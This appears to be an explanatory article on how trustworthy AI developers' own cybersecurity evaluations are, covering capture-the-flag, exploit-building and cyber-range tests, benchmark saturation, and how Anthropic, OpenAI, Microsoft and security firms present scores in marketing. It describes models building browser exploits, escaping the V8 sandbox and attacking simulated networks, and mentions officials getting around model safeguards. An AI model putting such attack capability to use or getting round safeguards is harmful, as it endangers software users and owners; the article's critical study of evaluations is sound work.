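# How reliable are the cybersecurity evaluations that AI companies publish about their own models?

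## What is a cybersecurity capability evaluation, and who publishes one?

A cybersecurity capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can find, exploit or fix security flaws in software. Developers, the companies that train AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, run these tests before releasing a model. They publish many of the results in a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Security companies, universities and government bodies also run tests. A vendor is any company that sells a model, as developers do, or a security product built on one. A vendor-published evaluation is one where the vendor of the tested model or product chose, ran or released the test.

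### One bug, and the words for it

Suppose a photo viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a picture's caption, and the programmer forgot to check how long the caption is. A 200-byte caption will overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The missing check is a vulnerability, a mistake in software that an attacker could use. Most over-long captions will crash the viewer, but with more work an attacker can choose the extra 136 bytes so that the viewer runs the attacker's instructions, for instance to send the user's files to a stranger. The doctored picture is an exploit, something that uses the vulnerability to make the software do what it should forbid.

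The people responsible for a program, its maintainers, decide whether a reported flaw is real and then fix it. As long as the viewer's maintainers don't know about the caption bug, it is a zero-day. Once somebody reports it, it can get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as a public repository of reports from software companies and outside researchers. The bug is then public, so test builders can use it, but a description of it may also end up in the text that developers use to train their next model. Testers call this contamination, because the model may have seen the answers.

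A language model on its own only produces text. It needs a harness to attack the photo viewer. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, such as a debugger, along with instructions, time and a budget. (The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, calls this a "scaffold".) A published score therefore always reflects both the model and its harness.

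Models also behave differently from one try to the next, so testers state how many tries they allowed. The usual notation is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model builds a working caption exploit in one attempt out of five, its pass@1 is 20%. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the same model's pass@5 on the same bug is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A benchmark's overall score is normally the average over all its tasks.

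### Six kinds of evidence

The evidence behind a claim about a model's hacking ability ranges from quiz questions to flaws in software that people use today. These kinds of evidence differ in how much of an attacker's job the model has to do itself.

Knowledge quizzes are the least demanding evaluations. The model answers questions, such as which line of the photo viewer copies the caption without checking its length, and a grader marks its answers against a key. AISI counts question-answer suites among its general testing methods. Quizzes need few resources and are easy to repeat, but a model that knows what an overflow is may not be able to use one. Developers seem to have stopped relying on them. The cyber tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the company withheld from general release in April 2026, include no quiz, and neither do those in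 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, as AISI explains the format, the model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", which is a string of characters. For example, a tester could put the flag in a file that only the photo viewer can read, and let the model send the viewer pictures. The model passes only if it produces the string. But someone designed the exercise to have a solution, so the model is guaranteed from the start that there is a flaw to find, a guarantee that doesn't exist with real software.

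Some evaluations test whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real programs. CyberGym, a public benchmark, has 1,507 tasks built on flaws that people had already discovered in open-source software. The model gets a general description of the flaw and has to find it. For the photo viewer, the tester would give the model an old version and a note that caption handling is faulty, and the model would have to produce a picture that triggers the fault.

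Reproductions are harder to grade in SEC-Bench Pro, which covers 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. Its public grader runs the model's trigger file against the vulnerable version, a version with that flaw patched, and the latest version. OpenAI found that these runs could not accurately establish whether the model had triggered the intended flaw, so it added a second AI agent to audit the work and told the benchmark's maintainer about the problem. Even a correctly graded reproduction leaves much untested. The description helps the model find the flaw, the flaw may be in the training data, and a crash falls far short of control of the machine.

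Exploit-building tests, which include the academic benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, cover that last stage. Anthropic's own test grew out of a project with Mozilla to find and patch flaws in its Firefox 147 browser. The model receives 50 categories of crash and a bare copy of the browser's JavaScript engine. It must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript by itself cannot do. Full code execution earns 1 point, a controlled crash 0.5, and no progress 0. Each category gets five trials, for a total of 250 runs.

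Anthropic reports that the test setup omits the browser's process sandbox, which confines a hijacked web page, along with other defences, so a full mark is not equivalent to a successful attack on someone browsing with Firefox. The 250 runs are also less varied than they look, because almost every successful one relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it could turn four distinct bugs into code execution, while Claude Opus 4.6 could do so with only one, and unreliably.

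A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. The caption exploit might get the model into one clerk's computer. The model would then have to find a reused password, move to a server, and continue until it reached a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. The outside testers whose work Anthropic summarises used ranges with outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. Mythos Preview completed one range that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more, but failed another that simulated industrial equipment.

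The main limitation of these ranges is that they had no active defences and little monitoring, and Anthropic's card limits its conclusion to small company networks with weak security. Testers have since made ranges harder. The network in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) went through a security design review and has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, still got through it in all 12 runs.

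Counts of new flaws in real software are the most realistic evidence. The tester gives the model a current version of a program without saying where to look. There is no answer key, so a finding counts when someone competent, ideally the software's maintainer, agrees that the flaw is real. Some testers also require a working exploit. Even in these tests, it matters exactly which version of the software the model attacks. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser under experts who could supervise for safety and check results, but could not give hints. After 29 hours the model had a working chain of exploits, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the shipped product. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

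A count of confirmed flaws doesn't show how many the model missed or how many false alarms people had to sort through. The search is also hard to repeat, because once maintainers fix the flaws, the next model faces different software. Still, there may be few alternatives. In June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that no unsaturated benchmark measured the ability to find vulnerabilities in source code, and turned to CVE counts for companies that had used Mythos Preview. Those counts had risen sharply, but they reflect how many people were looking for flaws as well as how good the model was.

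### Saturation, and the case of Cybench

A test is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. One example is Cybench, a public benchmark from 2024 made up of 40 CTF challenges from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 35 of them, with ten trials per challenge, and left out the other five because of what it calls infrastructural constraints. The model solved every challenge in every trial, a pass@1 of 100%, and Anthropic reasonably concluded that the benchmark is no longer informative enough about the best models.

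A perfect score on Cybench shows that a model can do at least what the test requires, but not how much more it can do. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, lists the scores in Anthropic's chart as 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.00 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Although Mythos Preview tied with the older Opus 4.6 on Cybench, it scored 0.83 on CyberGym to Opus 4.6's 0.67, and their results in the Firefox test were far apart.

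Small errors also matter more near the top of the scale. Anthropic warns that its Cybench figures may differ from those it published earlier, because it found that the grader had marked some successful submissions as wrong. Such an error could change the ranking of models with scores as close as 0.96 and 1.00.

New tests quickly become too easy for the models. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its in-house CTF set and CVE-Bench as saturated, and GPT-6 Astra already had a perfect score on one of the replacements, ExploitBench. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturate within months. In the same article, David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, says his agents beat every public cyber benchmark in four weeks. His claim also promotes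 his agents, but it is consistent with what the developers report.

### What developers report at the end of 2026

As a result, system cards from late 2026 contain few old-style puzzles. The table lists the main named tests that Anthropic and OpenAI reported between July and November.

| Test | What the model has to do | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits from known flaws in V8 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
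| ExploitGym | Build exploits from known flaws in a wider range of software | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long, multi-step attacks | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Firefox 147 | Build exploits from known Firefox crashes | Anthropic |
| OSS-Fuzz | Attack open-source programs from a Google-run bug-finding project | Anthropic |
| CVE Rediscovery | Find catalogued flaws again | Anthropic |
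| SEC-Bench Pro | Find known flaws in two JavaScript engines | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | OpenAI |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software targets, nearly all through zero-days | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | OpenAI |

Both companies' cards also include tests by outside organisations. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 includes range tests by AISI, and OpenAI's September card has a section on tests by Irregular, an AI security company. The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), separates the cyber evaluations that inform OpenAI's main risk decision from "additional informational assessments".

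Labs may report scores under the same test name but use different tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page lists CyScenarioBench scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models side by side, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from unique tasks. The column for Google's Gemini 4 has no cyber score.

### Who publishes the results

Developers are the most visible publishers, but different parties often build a test, run it and publish the result. Academics built ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself for the public results on both benchmarks, then gave the results and transcripts to those academics, who verified them.

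Security firms publish tests of other companies' models. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, tested it on 200 security-related coding tasks and called its performance middling. The tasks differed from most launch benchmarks, which mainly test whether a model can reproduce and attack flaws.

Commercial benchmark companies, whose business is largely or entirely measurement, also publish evaluations. Irregular is both one of these and a security firm. It tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, and Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* both report this main result, but it comes from a single measurement.

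Government institutes do not sell AI models. AISI, the institute that appears most often in these documents, has tested leading AI systems since November 2023 and publishes some of its findings under its own name.

### One score, two uses

Developers began to publish cyber scores partly as a safety measure, and in that setting a high score means a model may be dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It later concluded that Astra had reached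 it. In response, OpenAI tightened internal security around the model and planned to limit access to its advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first.

OpenAI then used the same results in Astra's launch announcement, where a high score gives security teams a reason to choose the model. The company reported Astra's perfect ExploitBench score alongside its previous model's 78.5%, and explained that the ability to develop zero-day exploits can help defenders find and patch weaknesses.

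The same happened with Anthropic's Mythos line. In April the company said it was keeping the model off the open market mainly because of its hacking skills. In November it offered one underlying model in two forms (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is for everyone and has strong safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 lists scores of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery below a price of $8 per million input tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill.

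Both uses can be honest, since a model that is good at breaking into software is more dangerous and, in the right hands, more useful. But the two audiences need different measurements. Someone worried about misuse wants to know the most the model could do, so testers often switch off the safeguards and allow large budgets. Even then, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might manage. A customer may get the model with safeguards on and will run it in another harness on a smaller budget, so for them the same score could easily be closer to an upper limit.

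## How do developers use the results to sell to businesses?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to start using them first.

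Anthropic restricted the release to participants in Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

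### A precaution that also advertises

There is a good case for the restriction as a precaution, because maintainers need time to fix flaws and a general release would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. The independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

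But the announcement would have worked as an advertisement even if Anthropic hadn't intended it to. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell freely is also telling customers that it is very good. The partner list included eleven well-known names, three of which (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) offer Claude through their own cloud services. The credits let participants build the model into their work before they had to pay for it.

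Remarks by Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, support both readings. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports him saying that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic therefore gave up less than the headlines implied. Graham also said that the feedback from early testing was "overwhelmingly clear" and that the company then chose the restricted launch. Anthropic has since widened access in steps, and on 6 October it opened three tiers to vetted security professionals. This gradual expansion is consistent with waiting for better safeguards and with building up demand.

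Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses on technology, argues that a developer's disclosures can both sell and inform. Its paper *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* discusses the reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how criminals and spies misuse their models, rather than evaluations of the models. "It is marketing, and we can't forget that," Forrester writes. Its reasoning is that distrust keeps many companies from buying AI, and the reports present a developer that catches and stops abuse. But Forrester also warns that security teams who dismiss the reports as hype will miss real information, since only the developers can see how attackers use their systems.

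The argument also applies to test scores, but not fully. A misuse report depends on logs that only the developer has, whereas anyone with access to the model can repeat a public benchmark. Readers can also compare the researchers' account of a benchmark result with the sales department's.

### What ExploitBench measures

The best-documented example starts with *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tested how far a model gets with a flaw after producing the first crash. It used 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model received a short description, the vulnerable source code and the patch, and had to build an exploit against a normal release build of V8 with its usual defences on.

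The most important of those defences is the V8 sandbox, a walled-off region of memory where V8 keeps a web page's JavaScript objects so that an attacker who corrupts one object cannot immediately reach the rest of the program. Lee and Brumley split the attacker's path through the sandbox and beyond it into 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers from tier 5 (easiest) to tier 1 (hardest). For three of the nine tested models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier on in the standard runs.

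| Tier | What the model must show | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| T4 | It triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| T3 | It gains some control over memory inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| T2 | It reads or writes memory outside the sandbox, or learns where the program keeps things there | 21 | 2 | 0 |
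| T1 | It redirects the program or runs code of its own | 18 | 1 | 0 |

An automated grader marks the work, with no human or AI judge. To test whether a model can read memory inside the sandbox, the grader hides a random number at a location there and checks whether the model's code returns it. The grader does this three times with the memory rearranged, and the model gets credit only if it succeeds every time. An audit found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none of them got credit. To pass the code execution test, the exploit must rename the program's main thread to a random string, which ordinary JavaScript can't do.

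Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. A flaw counted if any of the three runs succeeded. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 flaws, at an average cost of about $204 per run.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, gives a higher figure, 21 of 41. It combines the standard runs with a second set in which the harness sent automatic reminders, for example to carry on when the model stopped early. The second set alone produced 16 successes, so Mythos Preview must have succeeded on 13 flaws in both sets, on five only in the standard set, and on three only with reminders. The figure of 21 is correct, but it allows six attempts per flaw. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*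 wrongly attributes all 21 successes to the runs with reminders and describes the automatic reminders as human hints.

The lead over other models was large by either count. But Lee and Brumley left out two things an attacker needs: a payload that does something useful, and an exploit that still works when the attacker isn't sure of the target's exact version. They warn against reading the scores as a success rate for real attacks.

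### The chart on Anthropic's sales page

Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* includes the same tiers in a chart for business readers. Under the heading "From finding flaws to full system control", Anthropic describes T5 as "the model reaches vulnerable code" and T1 as "the model fully controls the system". According to the caption, only Mythos Preview passed T1, and other frontier models "still stop at the wall".

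Cheng and colleagues had described the same result more modestly. The top tier means running code anywhere in the V8 process, and they write that in a browser "this is like taking control over an entire tab". That would be a serious breach, but a browser also confines the process behind each tab, so an attacker who wants to control the whole computer normally needs another exploit.

The idea of full control in Anthropic's marketing also appears in Lee and Brumley's abstract, which describes the top of the ladder as "taking full control of the target". Their target is V8, but most business readers will take "the system" to mean a computer or a company network. Anthropic separately reported at the April launch that Mythos Preview had chained several Linux kernel flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of a machine. A chart of V8 results can't support that claim, or the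 page's broader claim that the model consistently breaks through operating system sandboxes.

The claim that only Mythos Preview passed T1 is also too strong. Cheng and colleagues mention that one other model achieved code execution on 2 of the 41 flaws, using a proprietary harness. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex software. (Lee and Brumley's preprint, a week older, reports one success.) Even without Codex, GPT-5.5 redirected the program on one flaw, which counts as T1 under the preprint's definition. Anthropic could truthfully have written that Mythos Preview was the only model to reach the top tier regularly. A buyer who reads the caption gets the ranking right but wrongly concludes that no competitor reached that tier.

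The sentence about the wall is also out of date. It was nearly right in May, but in August OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that together let an attacker escape the V8 sandbox. Google fixed the problem. A month later, OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. Anthropic has edited its page since then, as the September 2026 report in the reading list shows, but the page still includes the words "still stop at the wall".

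The text around the chart also leaves out several details from the research: the flaws were old, the models could see the patches, and Mythos Preview failed to reach the top tier on about half of the flaws.

In a June 2026 draft of the page, Anthropic placed nearly the same caption alongside quotations from executives at Microsoft, Cisco and Firefox, and ended with a "Contact sales" link. The draft may not have gone online in that exact form, so its layout is weaker evidence than the current text. It does show what Anthropic was selling at the time, because the chart featured Mythos but the draft advertised "Cyber defense powered by Claude Opus, available through our partners". SecurityWeek also reported that CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks and others were integrating Opus 4.7 into their platforms. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 reached code execution on none of the 41 flaws.

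That mismatch shrank on 21 August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Anthropic's Claude Security product could use Mythos 5. The product's customers can now use a successor to the model in the chart.

### OpenAI: careful announcements, then no scores at all

OpenAI sells its cyber models through a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The company checks who the customer is, then relaxes safeguards that would otherwise block much security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems.

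OpenAI wrote that this first version of the model with "Cyber" in its name was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability" and recommended the less restricted GPT-5.5 to most buyers. A customer could easily have assumed from the name that the Cyber model was the better hacker. The post also quoted customers, including Anthony Grieco of Cisco, but he praises Anthropic in its June draft too, so his praise doesn't help a buyer choose between the two companies.

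The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June, and this time OpenAI claimed it was more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym (compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5), 39.5% on ExploitGym (25.95%), and 69.8% on SEC-Bench Pro (63.1%). OpenAI explained what each benchmark tests and added that "benchmarks are only one part of the story".

The comparison with Anthropic rested on less evidence than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reproduces a table with only one score for Mythos 5, 83.8% on CyberGym, and dashes for the other two tests. OpenAI led by 1.8 percentage points on CyberGym, or about 27 of its 1,507 tasks.

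In August, OpenAI published results in which its new product, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than the cheaper, general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored higher on an internal test of finding flaws and writing them up, and it also did best on ExploitBench at the standard 300 turns. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own implementation of ExploitBench. The most striking number in the announcement is GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95.0% completion rate, against 1.5% for Sol. OpenAI labels this as a measure of how often the model agrees to carry out risky security requests, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a measure of skill.

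The product page has changed over the year. In June, OpenAI used it to explain the three access levels and invited customers to contact its team about the right model. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the current page, gives no benchmark scores. It has partner logos, an offer of $1 billion in credits, and counts from an open-source project, including 1,885 issues found and 458 patches accepted by maintainers. Leaving out the scores avoids a misleading chart, but it also gives readers no figure for checking the phrase "state-of-the-art models". The unfavourable August results are in a separate post that buyers have to find.

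### Microsoft: three scores for one system

Microsoft sells a system called MDASH, in which more than a hundred specialised AI agents search code for flaws, debate their findings and try to prove them. The agents run on models from several companies. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH in May with a CyberGym score of 88.45%, about five points above the next entry on the public leaderboard. Microsoft wrote that "the results speak for themselves", but later in the document it explained that it had used the benchmark's default setting, and it analysed the roughly 12% of tasks that the system had failed.

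By June the score had risen to 96.55%. Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* gives it in a headline as "96.55% on CyberGym Benchmark", without defining it. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) labels it "any crash" because it includes cases where the system crashed the program through a flaw other than the one in the task. The post is otherwise a good example of how to report a high score. It breaks down all 52 failures by stage, explains that Microsoft avoided a shortcut that might have reused known answers, and says that real software is messier than a fixed benchmark.

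The August launch of a cheaper version was less careful. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, claim that the system is "beating Mythos, Gemini and GPT on CyberGym". Their chart gives it 95.95% and puts four rivals between 83.2% and 85.6%. They do mention in the text that their figure is an any-crash score, but the full explanation is in a clarification at the foot of the post:

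- 96% if any crash counts
- 90.4% if at least one of the system's attempts must trigger the intended flaw
- 86.3% if the system must choose a single attempt and that one must trigger the intended flaw

The last figure is the one on CyberGym's leaderboard. It is nearly ten points, or about 145 tasks, below the bar in the chart. With that score, Microsoft would lead the best rival in the chart by 0.7 points instead of more than ten. The real lead could be wider, since the rivals might also lose points under the stricter rule, but the post doesn't say which rule produced their scores.

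The claim to have beaten GPT needs a further qualification because the winning system also uses GPT. Microsoft's small model handles up to 90% of the tasks and passes the hardest to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The result is good evidence that a well-built system can get more out of existing models at lower cost, but it gives little reason to think that Microsoft has trained a model that is better at hacking than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

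### Security firms that pass the claims on

A developer's test results also help other companies sell. On its *Daybreak Defense Network* page, OpenAI invites security firms to "embed OpenAI’s leading cyber reasoning to serve customers". Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* describes the upheaval since the Mythos launch as good for the industry's business.

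Some firms use the model's reputation in their marketing without citing a score. CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* presents the company as a founding member of Project Glasswing and states that its assessment of the model "confirms" that frontier AI works best alongside threat intelligence and company-wide monitoring, both of which CrowdStrike sells. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published on the day Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5, promotes a consulting service that now includes the model. The company adds that good results also require the right harness and expertise. Microsoft's engineers reached a similar conclusion from their own tests, though it also suits firms that sell harnesses and expertise.

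Bugcrowd, a security-testing company where Brumley also works, misreported an important part of a score when it said that GPT-5.5 had bypassed the V8 sandbox on "around 50%" of the ExploitBench flaws. In the preprint, GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on one or two of the 41 flaws, depending on the set-up. It gained some control *inside* the sandbox on 13 to 22, and the 50% probably came from the upper end of that range. Bugcrowd kept other qualifications, including that public models are no replacement for elite exploit developers. But a customer who relied on its figure would have thought that a model already on general sale could get through one of Chrome's main defences about half the time.

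## Why might a developer publish a misleading result, and what restrains it?

The errors in the companies' marketing described above mostly favoured the companies themselves. Self-interest could explain that, but so could haste or a copywriter who misunderstood the research. A company's incentive to mislead is a reason to check its results, but showing that a result is distorted requires a comparison, such as between Microsoft's chart and its own clarification, or someone else repeating the test.

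### What a high score is worth

The most direct reason to want a high score is sales. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000 each. A 1% increase in such customers would bring in at least $11.9 million. Buyers also seem to notice when a rival's model looks better. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considers this poor growth for the company and blames it partly on models that users liked less than OpenAI's Astra. These figures cover everything Anthropic sells, so they can't show how much revenue depends on a reputation for hacking skill.

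Investors are another audience, and a reputation for technical leadership is worth a great deal to a company that is going public. On 1 June, eight weeks after it unveiled Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, the company raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares opened 34% above the offer price on 19 November. The dates alone don't show that Anthropic timed or shaped the Mythos results for investors. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still plans to go public next year, which gives it a similar interest.

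Investors may also prefer a company that sounds safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page S-1 filing, including the risk that people use the company's models to write malware and attack infrastructure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still plays down the danger in the filing because it wants to sound like a normal company.

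Winning valuable government contracts is another possible motive, although Anthropic is an unusual example. In February, Nolan reports, President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic has a lot of business to win back, but a better score wouldn't settle a dispute over how the government may use its models.

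Evaluation results can also give a company influence over policy, because showing that its model has a dangerous ability strengthens its case for the rules it favours. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators on its own initiative, but wants any measures to pace frontier AI development to cover the whole industry. Alarming cyber results help the argument for industry-wide measures, whether or not anyone at Anthropic was thinking about policy when running the tests.

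Press attention is free and reaches people who will never open a system card. After the April announcement, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to call Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview a "terrifying warning sign". Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes that column and argues the opposite. The model's 16-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym looked to him like solid incremental progress, and he suggested that Mythos might be Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. The ExploitBench results, published a few weeks later, are hard to reconcile with that suggestion, because Mythos Preview far outperformed even the newer Opus 4.7. Sceptics can also overstate their case, and they too gain readers by doing so.

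### When a low score pays

A high cyber score can burden the developer. Astra's "Critical" rating meant tighter security and restricted access, and OpenAI would have avoided much of that with a result just below the threshold. A developer can get a lower result without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer attempts or poorer tools.

Governments can do a developer much more harm. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, in which the US Commerce Department told it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so by the end of that week it had shut both models down for everyone. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts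 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review.

The order was not based on high scores alone. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), and a senior official blamed the company's response to those concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Still, a weakness in the safeguards matters much more when the model is good at hacking. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes both models as cybersecurity-focused. A developer that watched this happen might well publish its next cyber results with less publicity.

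A developer can satisfy the pressures for high and low scores in a single release, so they don't cancel out. It can advertise first place on a benchmark and conclude in the system card that the model stays below the company's danger threshold, and both statements may be true. The main worry is therefore exaggeration on a sales page, and weak testing where a low result would allow an earlier release.

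### Misleading with true numbers

A developer usually chooses which tests to report, so it can mislead readers without publishing a false figure. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance alone decides which one scores higher on each of ten tests. Each developer can expect its model to win about five tests and has a 94.5% chance of at least three wins, so it can almost always publish a chart of three tests that its model won.

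A developer can also make its model look better by comparing it with last year's competitor, or with one that has missing scores, like Mythos 5 in OpenAI's June comparison. Developers choose which run or scoring rule to show, as Microsoft did with its any-crash chart. They also decide when to publish and when to update, and Anthropic's line about rivals stopping "at the wall" became more misleading the longer the company left it up.

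Developers have to leave some results out, because a system card that listed every test from a model's development would be too long to read. Careless reporting is also common among people with no product to sell. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving out error bars is therefore a defect in a developer's report, but weak evidence that the developer intended to mislead.

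### The best of ten equal models

Choosing the best of several runs raises a score even if no run is really better than the others. Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and tests each once on 40 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. In this case it is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points.

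If the noise in the ten results is independent, the highest will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.54 × 7.9, or about 62%. The developer can publish this score and describe the run accurately, but a customer who repeats the test on the winning variant should expect about 50%.

The effect grows with the number of variants and shrinks as the test gets longer. The table shows the expected best score among variants that each have a true pass rate of 50%, for a test of 40 tasks and for one of 1,507 tasks, the size of CyberGym.

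| Variants tested | Best score, 40 tasks | Best score, 1,507 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 50.7% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| 20 | 64.8% | 52.4% |

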